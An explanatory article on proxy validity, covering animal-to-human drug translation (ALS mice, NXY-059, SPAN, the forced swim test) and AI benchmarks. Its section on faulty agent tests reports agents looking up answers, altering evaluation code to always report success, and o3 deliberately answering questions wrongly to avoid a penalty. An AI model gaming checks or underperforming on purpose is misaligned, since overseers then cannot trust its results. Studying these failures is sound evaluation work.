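# Proxy validity: when results from animals, simulations and benchmarks are evidence about people and deployed AI systems

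## What a proxy test is and what can go wrong with it

A proxy test examines one system or outcome to learn about another that is harder to test directly. Researchers give a new drug to mice before they give it to people, grow human liver cells on a chip to find out whether a compound will poison a liver, and ask an AI model a fixed list of questions to estimate how well it will serve its users. The target is the people, setting or outcome that the tester wants to know about, such as patients or an AI system in use. Doubts about such inferences date back at least to 1012, when the Persian physician Ibn Sina warned that a medicine might act differently on a human body than on a lion's or a horse's, in a passage reprinted in *The role of systematic reviews in identifying the limitations of preclinical animal research*.

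Take a drug that protects mice from the damage of a stroke. The conclusion that it may help stroke patients rests on four premises:

1. The drug protected the mice, and chance or a faulty experiment did not merely make it seem so.
2. What the experimenters measured is the property they meant to measure, here damage of the kind that a stroke does.
3. Mice and patients are alike in whatever produces the effect.
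4. The measured outcome stands for the outcome that matters to patients, such as speaking and walking again.

Any of these premises can be false while the others are true. The stroke drug NXY-059 showed substantial promise in animals and then failed in human trials (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024, *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*). That failure alone doesn't show which premise was false. Depending on which it was, the remedy could be a more careful experiment, a better model of the disease, another species or another outcome.

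Internal validity concerns whether the drug protected the mice at all. According to *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?*, an animal experiment is internally valid when the differences between the groups of animals are due to the treatment, apart from random error. An experimenter who knows which mice received the drug can judge their recovery too generously and report a benefit that doesn't exist. That result is wrong about the mice, so there is no finding to apply to patients.

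Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the property its users say it measures. In *Threats to Validity in the Design and Conduct of Preclinical Efficacy Studies*, Henderson, Kimmelman and colleagues (2013) give the example of a researcher who uses rotational behaviour in animals as the only measure of parkinsonism, which in people includes tremor and cognitive symptoms. A drug may reduce the turning and still do little for the disease. They also apply the concept to the animal and the treatment. If an injection meant for a rat's tail vein ends up under the skin, the experiment no longer represents intravenous treatment. Face validity, a model's outward resemblance to its target, is a weaker standard. A rat that stops struggling in a tank of water may look despondent, but its behaviour may have nothing to do with human depression.

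A test has external validity if a result that is true of the tested system also holds in the target. People tolerate chocolate, but it can kill dogs because they cannot process some of its components. The Spanish researcher Lluís Montoliu gives this example in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of animal research and approval of therapies* (2024). Even a flawless experiment on dogs, with a sound measure of poisoning, would give the wrong answer about whether chocolate is dangerous to people.

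The measured outcome can fail to reflect the one that matters even in studies without animals. Ineichen and colleagues mention dementia trials that assess aspects of cognition with little relevance to patients. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as a blood value, that replaces the outcome patients care about. Henderson and colleagues count a badly matched outcome among the threats to construct validity, while drug regulators and statisticians treat surrogate endpoints as a separate subject.

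Authors define these terms differently, and many treat construct validity as part of external validity. Henderson and colleagues separate the two because the remedies differ. Researchers probe external validity by repeating an experiment in other strains, species or formulations, and construct validity by checking the theory that links the experiment to the clinic. Henderson and colleagues found 55 distinct recommendations in 26 guidelines for animal experiments, of which 19 concerned internal validity, 25 construct validity and only 6 external validity. Twenty-three of the guidelines addressed the choice of sample size, while eight recommended replication in a different species. These counts fit the complaint of Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga (2018), in *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity in preclinical animal research?*, that attempts to explain failed translation have focused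 on poor study design and neglected external validity. Predictive validity is how closely a test's results have followed outcomes in the target across many candidates. Researchers can measure it without knowing why the test succeeds or fails.

### The stages of testing

Drug developers first test compounds in chemical, protein and cell experiments, then test the more promising ones in animals. In the United States, a drug's sponsor, usually a company, must submit laboratory data on the drug's effects and toxicity before the first human trial. The law does not specify which tests the sponsor must run. In its draft *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encourages sponsors to replace animal studies where they can with new approach methodologies (NAMs), such as cell cultures and computer models.

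Trials in people then run in three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose in a small group. Phase 2 looks for early signs of benefit in patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients. The most trustworthy design is the randomised controlled trial (RCT), in which participants are randomly assigned to receive the drug or the comparison. Regulators review all the evidence and decide whether to approve the drug. Human trials are proxies too. Phase 2 results are used to predict phase 3 results, and phase 3 results are used to predict how the drug will work in ordinary practice, where patients are often older and sicker than trial volunteers.

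The sequence for an AI model is looser. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Before release, they or outside evaluators test for dangerous abilities and harmful tendencies. After release, people use the system for real tasks. Unlike a mouse standing in for a patient, the model that developers test is usually the same one they release, so proxy and target differ mostly in the tasks, the tools, the form of the questions and the people asking them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that results in one format do not reveal how large the difference will be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the world, and cites a medical study in which models with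 strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers among more than 300,000 real interactions.

Inferring from a benchmark to a deployed AI system relies on the same premises as inferring from mice to people. A high score on medical exam questions is a reason to trust a medical chatbot only if the answers were not in its training data, the questions measure clinical judgement, the chatbot performs as well with anxious patients as on exam questions, and correct answers improve patients' health.

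### Validity for a context of use

The FDA defines validation as a process that establishes the accuracy, reliability and relevance of a procedure "for a specific context of use", meaning the particular question and decision that the result is to inform. The agency's examples include choosing a dose, deciding how closely to monitor trial participants, and explaining a side effect that has already appeared. In this sense, validity depends on the use as well as the test, though researchers often speak of a "validated" model as though validity were a property of the test alone.

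Animal studies of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, were good evidence for deciding whether the drug was worth trying, but not for judging one of its dangers. Ineichen and colleagues note that it worked well in animal studies of the disease and again in human trials. The animal studies did not detect a severe side effect, because that effect comes from a virus that rodents do not carry. More mice, stricter blinding or a better measure of recovery would not have revealed it.

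The same holds for models of disease. An animal with an acute (sudden and short-lived) illness is a poor model for patients with the chronic form, but Henderson and colleagues point out that the results may still hold for people with the acute form. *A meta-analysis of threats to valid clinical inference in preclinical research*, on the cancer drug sunitinib, goes further and argues that one can judge construct validity meaningfully only against a particular, matched clinical trial.

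Regulators already work this way with methods that use no animals. The FDA has accepted laboratory-grown human skin in place of mice for predicting allergic skin reactions, where scientists understand the biological pathway well. That acceptance does not extend to liver damage, for which the FDA's draft guidance describes a model with the relevant liver cells and a working metabolism. The FDA will also consider results from a test that has not been fully validated, weighing them together with everything else known about the drug.

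### How 5% and 86% can both be true

The umbrella review (a review of reviews) by Ineichen and colleagues is the most cited recent attempt to measure how often therapies move successfully from animals to people. They searched three databases up to August 2023 and kept 122 systematic reviews, which covered 367 therapeutic interventions for 54 diseases. For each intervention, they looked up the first animal study, the first human study, the first randomized controlled trial (RCT) and any approval. Of the 281 interventions first studied in animals more than ten years earlier, 50% had reached a human study, 40% an RCT and 5% approval. The abstract also reports an "86% concordance between positive results in animal and clinical studies".

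The 5% is the share of therapies that make it all the way to the pharmacy. The other 95% includes drugs whose developers ran out of money, as well as drugs that did nothing for mice and went no further, although in those cases the animal test may have worked as intended.

The 86% comes from a smaller group of 62 therapies, each with at least five published animal studies. For these therapies, 79% of 1,496 animal studies were positive, as were 62% of 515 clinical studies and 50% of 220 RCTs. For each therapy, Ineichen and colleagues divided the share of human studies that were positive by the share of animal studies that were positive. They then pooled the ratios, which gave 0.86 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 0.92. (Their methods section describes dividing animal by human, but only human over animal fits a value below 1.) Positive results were therefore somewhat less common in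 people than in animals, but this doesn't mean that 86% of the therapies that worked in animals also worked in people.

Suppose one drug succeeds in 90% of animal studies and 60% of human studies, and another succeeds in 60% of animal studies and 90% of human studies. The ratios of human to animal success rates are 0.67 and 1.5. Their average, with equal weights and on the logarithmic scale usual for ratios, is exactly 1. By this measure the agreement is perfect, even though the animal studies ranked the two drugs in the wrong order.

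The breakdown by field confirms that the two figures measure different things.

| Field | Therapies followed for 10+ years | Reached a human study | Reached an RCT | Approved | Ratio of positive results (therapies compared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% | 0.86 (62) |
| Circulatory, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% | 0.88 (12) |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% | 0.66 (3) |
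| Musculoskeletal | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% | 0.67 (6) |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% | 0.60 (7) |

Of the four fields, circulatory therapies show the highest agreement but have almost no approvals. Cancer therapies have the most approvals despite much lower agreement, though three therapies are far too few to draw a conclusion from.

Both numbers depend on which therapies the study included. Ineichen and colleagues drew theirs from reviews about translation, which they name as their main limitation. Researchers may write such reviews more often in fields where something has already reached patients, which would raise the 5% approval rate. The mix of diseases lowers it, because circulatory therapies make up well over half of the 281 and the approval rate among the rest is roughly one in ten.

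The 86% figure covers only therapies that were later tested in people, and only published studies. The reviewers graded each trial by its investigators' own conclusions, on any outcome, and investigators tend to present their results favourably. Of the therapies that reached people, 31% had their first documented animal experiment after their first clinical trial, so for these the animal work could not have forecast the first human result. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody knows how drugs abandoned after animal tests would have fared in patients. This evidence therefore cannot show whether animal tests stopped useless drugs or discarded good ones.

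Earlier samples show how much the measured agreement between animal and human results depends on which cases are chosen. *Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 101 articles that announced new treatments based on animal data. Sixteen of the treatments went into clinical trials and twelve had a positive result, which is three-quarters of those tested and about an eighth of those announced. Perel and colleagues instead picked six interventions because the human evidence on them was already clear. According to *Retrospective harm benefit analysis of pre-clinical animal research for six treatment interventions*, the animal results agreed with the human evidence for two, agreed in part for one and disagreed for three.

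The dispute over animal research begins with the steepest loss in the review, from 40% at the RCT stage to 5% at approval. Ineichen and colleagues see two possible explanations. The demands of RCTs and regulators may shut out useful treatments, or weak design in animal studies and early trials may produce promising results that don't hold up later. They lean towards weak design. The geneticist Robin Lovell-Badge, in the Science Media Centre's collection, replies that such late failures may have nothing to do with the animal studies, since rival treatments overtake some drugs and cost stops others. Filipova and colleagues, who are critics of animal testing, found that biological reasons such as toxicity or lack of benefit made up about 77% of the reported causes in 36 datasets on clinical failure. That leaves less room for commercial explanations, but it doesn't show how many failures came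 from misleading animal results rather than a badly chosen dose or group of patients, which they concede they did not measure.

Critics therefore cite the 5%, which counts every loss on the way to approval as a failure to translate from animals to people. Defenders cite the 86%, which leaves out therapies that never reached a trial and counts a positive early trial as a success. Both sides tend to overstate what their number shows. Magee (2024), in *New study finds that "just 5% of animal-tested drugs" make it to market*, written for the British advocacy group Understanding Animal Research, takes the 86% to mean that positive animal results "were translated" into positive human trials, and the research association EARA reads it in much the same way. Sueur (2026), a critic, describes the 5% in *The 5% Problem* as the approval rate of interventions that succeed in animals, although the review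 counted all those tested in animals, successful or not. Non-partisan work contains similar mistakes. Huang, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation*, which Ineichen co-wrote, cite the review for an estimate that up to 95% of therapies found safe and effective in animals "fail when tested in humans", although half of the therapies the review followed never reached a human study.

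Sueur grants that the 5% does not directly measure how badly animal models perform, because drugs miss approval for many reasons. He also argues, plausibly, that unpublished negative studies inflate the 86%. But his conclusion that the true translation rate is probably 5% or less does not follow. Correcting for missing studies might lower the agreement between animal and human results a lot, but the corrected figure would still measure agreement rather than how often drugs are approved.

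## Whether the result is true of the tested system itself

A drug that fails in patients after succeeding in animals may never have worked in the animals, so internal validity is the first thing to check. A false result can come from chance or bias. Chance scatters results around the truth, and larger groups reduce the scatter. Bias pushes results in one direction, so a larger experiment with the same bias produces a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

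### The ALS mouse

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) is a fatal disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. About 3% of cases come from mutations in the SOD1 gene, and the standard animal model is a mouse that carries 23 copies of a mutated human SOD1 gene. By 2008, at least 50 publications had described treatments that prolonged this mouse's life. Only one drug, riluzole, had helped patients, prolonging their lives by perhaps two months.

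Scott, Kranz and colleagues (2008), in *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model*, expected to reproduce the published successes. Over five years they screened more than 70 drugs in 18,000 mice, and none had a statistically significant effect on survival. They also designed stricter experiments to retest eight drugs that other laboratories had reported as effective.

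| Drug | Mice per group, original study | Gain in lifespan, original study | Mice per group, retest | Gain in lifespan, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI-P131 | 24–28 | 49% | 40 | 1.9% |
| Creatine | 12 | 19.8% | 40 | 0.7% |
| Thalidomide (100 mg/kg) | 10–12 | 16% | 24 | −1.9% |
| Minocycline | 7 | 15.8% | 48 | −0.6% |
| Ceftriaxone | 20 | 10.7% | 63 | 1.0% |
| Riluzole (22 mg/kg) | 8 | 10.4% | 40 | 2.0% |

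The explanation lay in the records of 5,429 of their mice. About 87% had died of ALS at an average age of 134 days, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 days. Another 10% had died of something else, such as an infection or an injection injury, at 100 days on average. The remaining 2.6% had inherited fewer copies of the mutated gene and lived for 195 days on average. One of these long-lived mice in a treated group of ten raises the group's average survival by about six days, and one early death from infection among ten control mice lowers the control average by about three. Together, these two mice make a drug with no effect appear to extend survival by roughly 7%.

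Littermates also tend to die at similar ages. A pedigree check on some of the longest-lived mice traced them to a single father. If an experimenter happens to put most of a long-lived litter in the treated group, the family's longevity will look like an effect of the drug. Suppose the lifespans of littermates have a correlation of 0.3 and each group consists of whole litters of four. The variance of the group's average is then 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times what it would be for unrelated mice, so 24 mice provide about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Scott and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing every treated mouse with a littermate of the same sex in the control group.

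Even when neither group receives a drug, the average lifespans of two groups differ by chance. If lifespans have a standard deviation of *s* days and each group has *n* unrelated mice, the difference between the averages has a standard error of *s* × √(2/*n*). For mice that died of ALS with the full set of genes, *s* is 10 days, and including the other deaths in the proportions above raises it to about 19.5 days. The last column below gives the chance that two untreated groups differ by more than 5%, roughly the smallest effect that published papers usually reported.

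| Mice per group | Deaths counted | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a gap above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | 8.7 days | 45% |
| 24 | All | 5.6 days | 24% |
| 10 | ALS only, full gene copies | 4.5 days | 13% |
| 24 | ALS only, full gene copies | 2.9 days | 2% |

Half of these gaps would favour the treated group. The formula assumes that the averages are normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Its results are still close to what Scott and colleagues found when they repeatedly drew two groups of four from the records of untreated mice. Their groups differed by more than 5% in 58% of draws when they counted all deaths and in 36% when they counted only the relevant ones. The formula gives 63% and 34%. Most of the published studies they reviewed used five to ten animals per group.

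A statistical test should stop most of these gaps from passing as discoveries, because a correct test has a false-positive rate of 5% whatever the group size. But standard tests assume that lifespans are independent and come from a single population, and litters and unrelated deaths violate these assumptions. Small groups also exaggerate real effects. With ten mice per group and clean data, a difference must exceed about nine days, or 7%, to count as significant, so a drug with a true benefit of 3% can pass only if chance makes the benefit look more than twice as large.

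Scott and colleagues found that 69 of 81 published effects fell within the noise they had measured, and concluded that most of the published effects were probably random variation. Their retests had more than a 90% chance of detecting effects as large as those first published, so bad luck is unlikely to explain eight failures. But the retests could not rule out small benefits. Reliably detecting a 3% difference would take more than 200 mice per group, and riluzole's effect in the mouse may be smaller than 3%.

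Excluding unrelated deaths can also bias the result. An experimenter who knows which mice received the drug can find reasons to discard those that don't fit the hoped-for result, and a toxic drug may cause early deaths that look unrelated to ALS. Scott and colleagues therefore recommend defining the endpoint uniformly and keeping technicians and investigators from knowing which animals received the drug.

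### NXY-059 and the missing precautions

After earlier failures, a group of academics and companies drew up the STAIR criteria for animal evidence on stroke drugs, which call for testing in both sexes, in more than one laboratory and in primates, among other things. The animal research on NXY-059, a stroke drug that traps free radicals, seemed to meet all of them. A first clinical trial, SAINT I, then found a small but significant benefit on one of its main outcomes. The second, SAINT II, compared the drug with a placebo in 3,306 patients, starting treatment within six hours of the first symptoms. *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (2007) reports that the drug had no significant effect on disability in this trial (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.06, where 1 means no difference) and no benefit on any secondary outcome.

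*Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia*, a meta-analysis of nine publications with results for 408 animals, found that the drug had reduced the volume of dead brain tissue by 43% on average. The reduction was 20% in publications that reported assigning animals to groups at random and 53% in the rest. It was 25% where the person inducing the stroke did not know which treatment the animal would receive and 54% elsewhere. Blinding the person who measured the damage made no significant difference. Summaries of the NXY-059 case often treat the two kinds of blinding as one precaution.

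These precautions prevent different sources of bias. Without random assignment, the healthier animals can end up in the treated group. In a survey, some stroke researchers said they had randomised their animals when they had only picked them "at random from the cage", which may mean that they took the slowest first. A surgeon who knows that the next rat will receive the drug may unintentionally cause a milder stroke. Only one of the nine publications satisfied all the STAIR criteria on study quality. The drug had passed because different papers met different criteria, but a precaution in one experiment cannot remove bias from another.

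Still, bias does not fully explain the failure in patients. A 20% reduction remained in the randomised studies, and if it was real, the drug did protect animals. The reduction was 18% in rats with high blood pressure and 48% in healthy animals. Only 7% of the animals had high blood pressure, compared with 77% of the patients in SAINT II. Nine publications are too few to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of sicker animals. Treatment also came later in people, an average of 228 minutes after the first symptoms, compared with a median of 145 minutes in the animal studies.

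### Studies that nobody published

Even a set of faultless experiments can mislead if researchers publish only the successes. The reviewers of the NXY-059 literature knew of neutral or negative results that had been submitted to journals but not published, but they had too few publications to estimate the loss statistically. According to the review *How to Pick a Neuroprotective Drug in Stroke Without Losing Your Mind?*, 95% of published animal studies of drugs to protect the brain reported positive outcomes. That share is implausibly high, because even if every drug worked and every experiment had an 80% chance of detecting its effect, only about 80% of the studies would be positive. Selective publication could explain the excess, and so could researchers measuring several outcomes and emphasizing the one that improved.

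A funnel plot can help detect missing studies by plotting each study's result against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true effect, while small ones should scatter evenly on both sides of it. A gap on the unfavourable side suggests that small studies with disappointing results were not published. *A combined pre-clinical meta-analysis and randomized confirmatory trial approach* found such a gap in stroke research on mice that lack NOX2, a gene proposed as a drug target. The published studies showed smaller areas of brain damage in these mice, but small studies with the opposite result appeared to be missing. Only 15% of the studies reported randomisation. A gap does not prove that studies are missing, because small studies are often also the least careful, and poor methods can produce the same lopsided pattern.

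### Running an animal experiment like a clinical trial

In 2019 the US National Institutes of Health set up the Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN) to test stroke treatments in rodents under the rules of a clinical trial. *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* (Lamb, Nagarkatti and colleagues, 2026) describes the network, in which six laboratories tested six treatments in 2,615 rodents. A separate coordinating centre assigned the animals at random and packed the drugs in identical vials so that the surgeon could not recognise them. Laboratories uploaded videos of the animals' behaviour, and raters scored them without knowing the treatment. Every animal had a numbered ear tag from the day it arrived, which made it hard to selectively drop animals from the records.

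The main outcome was which way animals turned in a corner about 30 days after the stroke. Healthy rodents turn left and right about equally often, but those with damage on one side of the brain tend to favour one direction. The trial had four stages, and after each of the first three the statisticians could drop a treatment that had crossed a preset boundary for futility or success. Without preset boundaries, researchers who keep checking the data and stop at the first good result will find false successes more often than the stated 5%.

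*Evolving Clinical–Translational Investigations of Cerebroprotection in Ischemic Stroke* lists the candidates as fasudil, fingolimod, tocilizumab, veliparib, uric acid and remote ischaemic conditioning, which briefly restricts the blood flow to a limb. None dropped out after the first stage, three did after the second and two after the third. Only uric acid remained, and it crossed the boundary for success. The network used young, healthy mice in the first stage and then added old mice, obese mice and rats with high blood pressure. The other five may have failed because the later stages supplied more data, or because the treatments do not work in sicker animals, so their failure does not show that they had looked good only because of sloppy experiments.

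The evidence for uric acid is weaker than its survival in the trial suggests. A university press release on Medical Xpress, *Research team describes new preclinical system to better turn lab discoveries* (2023), reported no sign of benefit on the secondary outcomes, and the investigators recommended more animal studies before any human trial. A month later, Clinical Research News wrote in *Multi-Lab Preclinical Model Aims To Solve The Reproducibility Crisis* (2023) that the University of Iowa was moving the drug into clinical trials. In *Uric Acid Stroke Cerebroprotection Transcended Sex, Age, and Comorbidities* (2025), SPAN investigators concluded that the benefit held in both sexes, in old animals and in animals with other illnesses. This is encouraging, but the paper reanalyses the network's own trial, so it is not an independent replication.

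Strict rules also leave some gaps. *A robust and reproducible automated MRI pipeline for quantifying tissue outcomes*, which covers the network's brain scans, reports that of 1,772 mice that survived surgery, 82% had a scan on day 2 and only 60% had one on day 30. If a treatment changes which animals live long enough for the second scan, comparing the survivors' brains can mislead, even if the coordinating centre randomised the animals well at the start.

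### Faulty tests of AI agents

An AI benchmark can also give a wrong result for the model it tested. This problem is especially serious for agents, AI systems that use tools such as a web browser or a database over many steps. Most agent benchmarks record only whether the final result passed. A log is a step-by-step record of what an agent received, did and produced. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs and classified the errors that they and other evaluators had found.

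Some errors make a score too high. Agents in cybersecurity tests found the answers in online blogs, and web-browsing agents went to the site that hosted the benchmark's data. In coding tests where the task was to fix a fault in existing software, agents found later versions of the code in the project's version history. Other agents changed the evaluation code so that it always reported success.

Other errors make a score too low. Some tests lack a tool that the agent needs, or count a refusal as an inability to do the task. In CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, overly strict grading underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. A model may also fail on purpose. In one log, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would face a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and so should answer some incorrectly.

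Kirgis and colleagues then closely examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 tasks in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer while following a written company policy. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. AI judges read the logs and assessed whether the agent's answer should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked each flagged task by hand. Half of the tasks were flawed. Nine had an official answer that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

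The usual score on this benchmark is the share of tasks that an agent completes on all of several attempts, here five. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average across 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. That is about 10.4 of 50 tasks before and 10 of 25 after, so the average agent had reliably passed almost none of the flawed tasks. More attempts would not have revealed the problem. They reduce random error, but a wrong answer key introduces bias, because an agent that gives the right answer fails every time.

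The search started from tasks that agents failed, so it was much better suited to finding errors that lower scores than errors that raise them. The score on a fully repaired benchmark could therefore be below 40%. Kirgis and colleagues learned afterwards that another group had already found many of the same faults, which gives some independent support to the diagnosis of the flawed tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should read logs even when a benchmark is carefully designed, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut that a capable agent will find. But people cannot read millions of words of logs, so evaluators use AI judges, which also make mistakes. The paper recommends measuring the judges' error rate by comparing their labels with human ones on logs that nobody used to write the judges' instructions, though this does not remove the errors.

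### A bad experiment or the wrong model

The most direct way to tell whether an experiment was at fault is to repeat it in the same system with its flaws corrected. If the effect disappears, the first experiment was bad, and switching to a different species would have been the wrong remedy. If the effect persists but patients do not benefit, the fault lies in the model, the measured outcome or the human trial. By this standard, the published ALS successes were mostly bad experiments. The case of NXY-059 remains undecided because the effect was smaller in the better animal studies but did not disappear.

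*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) distinguishes predictive validity from reliability, the consistency of repeated measurements. Larger samples improve only reliability, so they cannot make up for a poor model.

To test an animal model, researchers need a positive control, which is a treatment already known to work in people. If a sound experiment cannot detect the treatment's effect in the animal, the model is suspect. Riluzole is too weak for this purpose. Lithium briefly seemed a better candidate because one research group had reported that it helped both the ALS mouse and patients. Gill, Kidd and colleagues (2009), in *No Benefit from Chronic Lithium Dosing*, repeated the mouse experiment with 27 or 28 animals per group. They split siblings between the groups, and the investigators did not know which animals received lithium. They found no benefit, and three later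 clinical trials found none in patients, so neither of the original results was replicated.

The ALS retests had no positive control, so their results have two possible explanations. Creatine, celecoxib and minocycline failed both in the careful mouse experiments and in human trials, so Scott and colleagues note that the mouse may have predicted the human results correctly. They also suggest that the mouse's 23 copies of the gene may cause a disease so aggressive that only a drug that blocks SOD1 itself could slow it. If so, the mouse results would match every failed trial, but a drug that worked in people would probably fail in the mouse too. *Lack of Effect of Methylene Blue in the SOD1 G93A Mouse Model* argues that chance and selective reporting probably cannot explain all the modest benefits seen in these mice, and that the animal may represent only the small group of patients with SOD1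 mutations. This is compatible with the findings of Scott and colleagues, because they retested only a few of the published treatments and a field can have both bad experiments and an unsuitable mouse.

For AI agents, whether a result is true of the tested system depends on what the evaluator claims to have tested. Kirgis and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test that stops an agent after it uses up a fixed allowance of text. This limit makes the measurement wrong if the score is supposed to show how well the agent can attack computer systems in general. If the score describes only that agent with that allowance, the measurement is correct, though it remains open whether real attackers would work under the same limit.

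## Animals given a disease and AI models given a fault

Even a careful experiment on sick mice is weak evidence about patients if the mice have a different illness. Laboratory animals seldom develop the human disease a researcher wants to study, so the researcher produces some of its features by editing a gene, performing surgery, giving a drug or causing stress. With such an induced model, the researcher knows what caused the illness and when it began, and can compare sick animals with healthy ones that are otherwise alike, but patients may have fallen ill for another reason.

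Rodents become hyperactive and produce more stress hormones after a surgeon removes their olfactory bulbs, the parts of the brain that process smell. Depressed people can show the same signs, and researchers have used the operation to model depression. But people who lose their sense of smell do not report becoming depressed, as Belzung and Lemoine (2011) point out in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*.

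A treatment's effect in animals can carry over to patients even when the induced and natural illnesses have different causes, if the treatment acts on a later step that both illnesses share. There is no reason to expect this if the treatment only undoes what the experimenter did. For example, the drug reserpine empties nerve cells of serotonin and related chemical messengers and makes rodents sluggish. A compound that restores the messengers will rouse the animals whether or not a shortage of them causes depression in people.

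Genetic diseases allow a closer match. A mutation in a single gene causes Huntington's disease, and researchers can put the same mutation into mice. Even then, different strains represent different parts of the disease. Athéa and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, consider the R6/2 strain suitable for short experiments and possibly for studying the juvenile form. In the zQ175 strain, nerve cells malfunction progressively without obvious cell death, which makes it more useful for studying the period before symptoms appear. The cause of disease in the ALS mouse also occurs in people, but in few patients.

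An intervention can also change more than the researcher intended. Athéa and Heck note that when a researcher edits one gene, other genes may become more or less active to compensate. The animal's condition then results from both the edit and the compensation, and the researcher may not know which other genes were affected.

### Willner's three criteria

In 1984 Paul Willner proposed three criteria for judging animal models of depression, and researchers now apply them to other mental disorders as well. In brief, the animal should have similar symptoms (face validity) with similar causes (construct validity) and should respond to the same drugs (predictive validity). Van den Berg (2022), in *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*, quotes the full definitions, which are more demanding:

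- **Face validity:** The animal resembles depressed patients in several respects that are specific to depression and occur together in some group of patients. It has no features that patients lack. Antidepressants work only, or work better, when the animal receives them repeatedly.
- **Construct validity:** Researchers can interpret both the animal's behaviour and the human feature unambiguously, and the two are homologous, meaning that they correspond in kind and not just in appearance. Evidence and theory both connect the human feature to depression.
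- **Predictive validity:** The model responds to antidepressants of different types, misses none that works in patients and does not respond to drugs that fail in patients. Drugs that are more potent in patients are also more potent in the model.

Willner uses the term "predictive validity" more narrowly than usual, to cover only the response to treatment. A model can satisfy it with drugs that doctors already prescribe, even if it has never predicted how a new drug would perform.

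Willner applied the criteria to learned helplessness. In Martin Seligman's experiments, dogs given electric shocks they could not escape later accepted shocks passively, even when they could escape. Several kinds of antidepressant reversed this behaviour, while drugs that do not help depressed patients had no effect, so the model did well on predictive validity. Its face validity was more doubtful. Helpless animals show many signs that resemble symptoms of depression, but helplessness also accompanies other psychiatric disorders.

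Infant monkeys separated from their mothers first protest and then become withdrawn, much as young children do after the same loss, and presumably for the same reason. The monkeys therefore seem to be a good model of the childhood reaction. But Willner found no consensus on how that reaction relates to depression in adults, so a drug that helps the monkeys might not help most of the patients who take antidepressants.

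Later researchers disagreed about which criterion matters most, partly because they defined the terms differently. Belzung and Lemoine found that many discussions of construct validity considered only the cause of the illness and ignored whether the same process produces the symptoms in animals and people. They replaced the three criteria with nine, which separately assess the species, the strain, early experiences that make an individual vulnerable, events that trigger the illness in adulthood, the underlying mechanism, behaviour, biological markers, the effects of the triggers and the effects of treatment. Under this scheme, separating newborn rats from their mothers is a good model of early vulnerability but a poor model of what triggers depression in adulthood. A researcher can add the missing trigger, for instance by also exposing the grown rats to stress.

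Researchers also changed what they wanted the animal to represent. Van den Berg describes how some in the mid-twentieth century tried to reproduce a whole psychiatric syndrome, whereas by the 2000s many modelled only one component, such as the loss of pleasure. Athéa and Heck argue that nobody can judge a model organism without first stating the research question. They also criticise Willner's criteria. Rodent tests for depression use behaviours that people do not show, and researchers accept these behaviours as signs of depression mainly because existing antidepressants reverse them. The resemblance to patients is therefore not independent support for the model, because it rests on the same drug results as predictive validity.

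### The forced swim test

This criticism applies to the forced swim test, which Porsolt and colleagues introduced in the late 1970s. An experimenter puts a rat or mouse into a cylinder of water that it cannot climb out of. According to *Behavioral Assessment of Sensory, Motor, Emotion, and Cognition in Rodent Models*, rats usually spend 15 minutes in the water and another 5 minutes a day later. Mice have a single 6-minute session, and observers score the last 4 minutes. The animals swim and try to climb, but float more and more over time. A normal mouse floats for 120 to 140 of the 240 scored seconds. A compound that shortens this time counts as a possible antidepressant.

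Most established antidepressants shorten the time animals spend floating, according to *Selecting an Appropriate Animal Model of Depression*, though DBA/2 mice give negative results. Electroshock treatment, which doctors use when drugs fail, also reduces floating in rats. But *Differential expression of Dusp1 and immediate early response genes in the hippocampus* reports false positives for barbiturates and benzodiazepines, two groups of sedatives. The test therefore produces both false negatives and false positives, which Willner's definition of predictive validity rules out.

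It is difficult to say how accurately the forced swim test predicts whether a drug will work in patients. *Evidence-based severity assessment of the forced swim test in the rat* cites several reviews in which licensed antidepressants affected floating, but warns that researchers tend not to publish negative results. *Protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis of data from preclinical studies* contrasts the many positive swim tests with the failure of some antidepressants in clinical trials. That contrast alone doesn't show that the test is inaccurate, just as low approval rates alone don't. To measure accuracy, researchers would need the swim results for a complete set of compounds, including those that had no effect on the animals, and the outcomes of the same compounds in patients.

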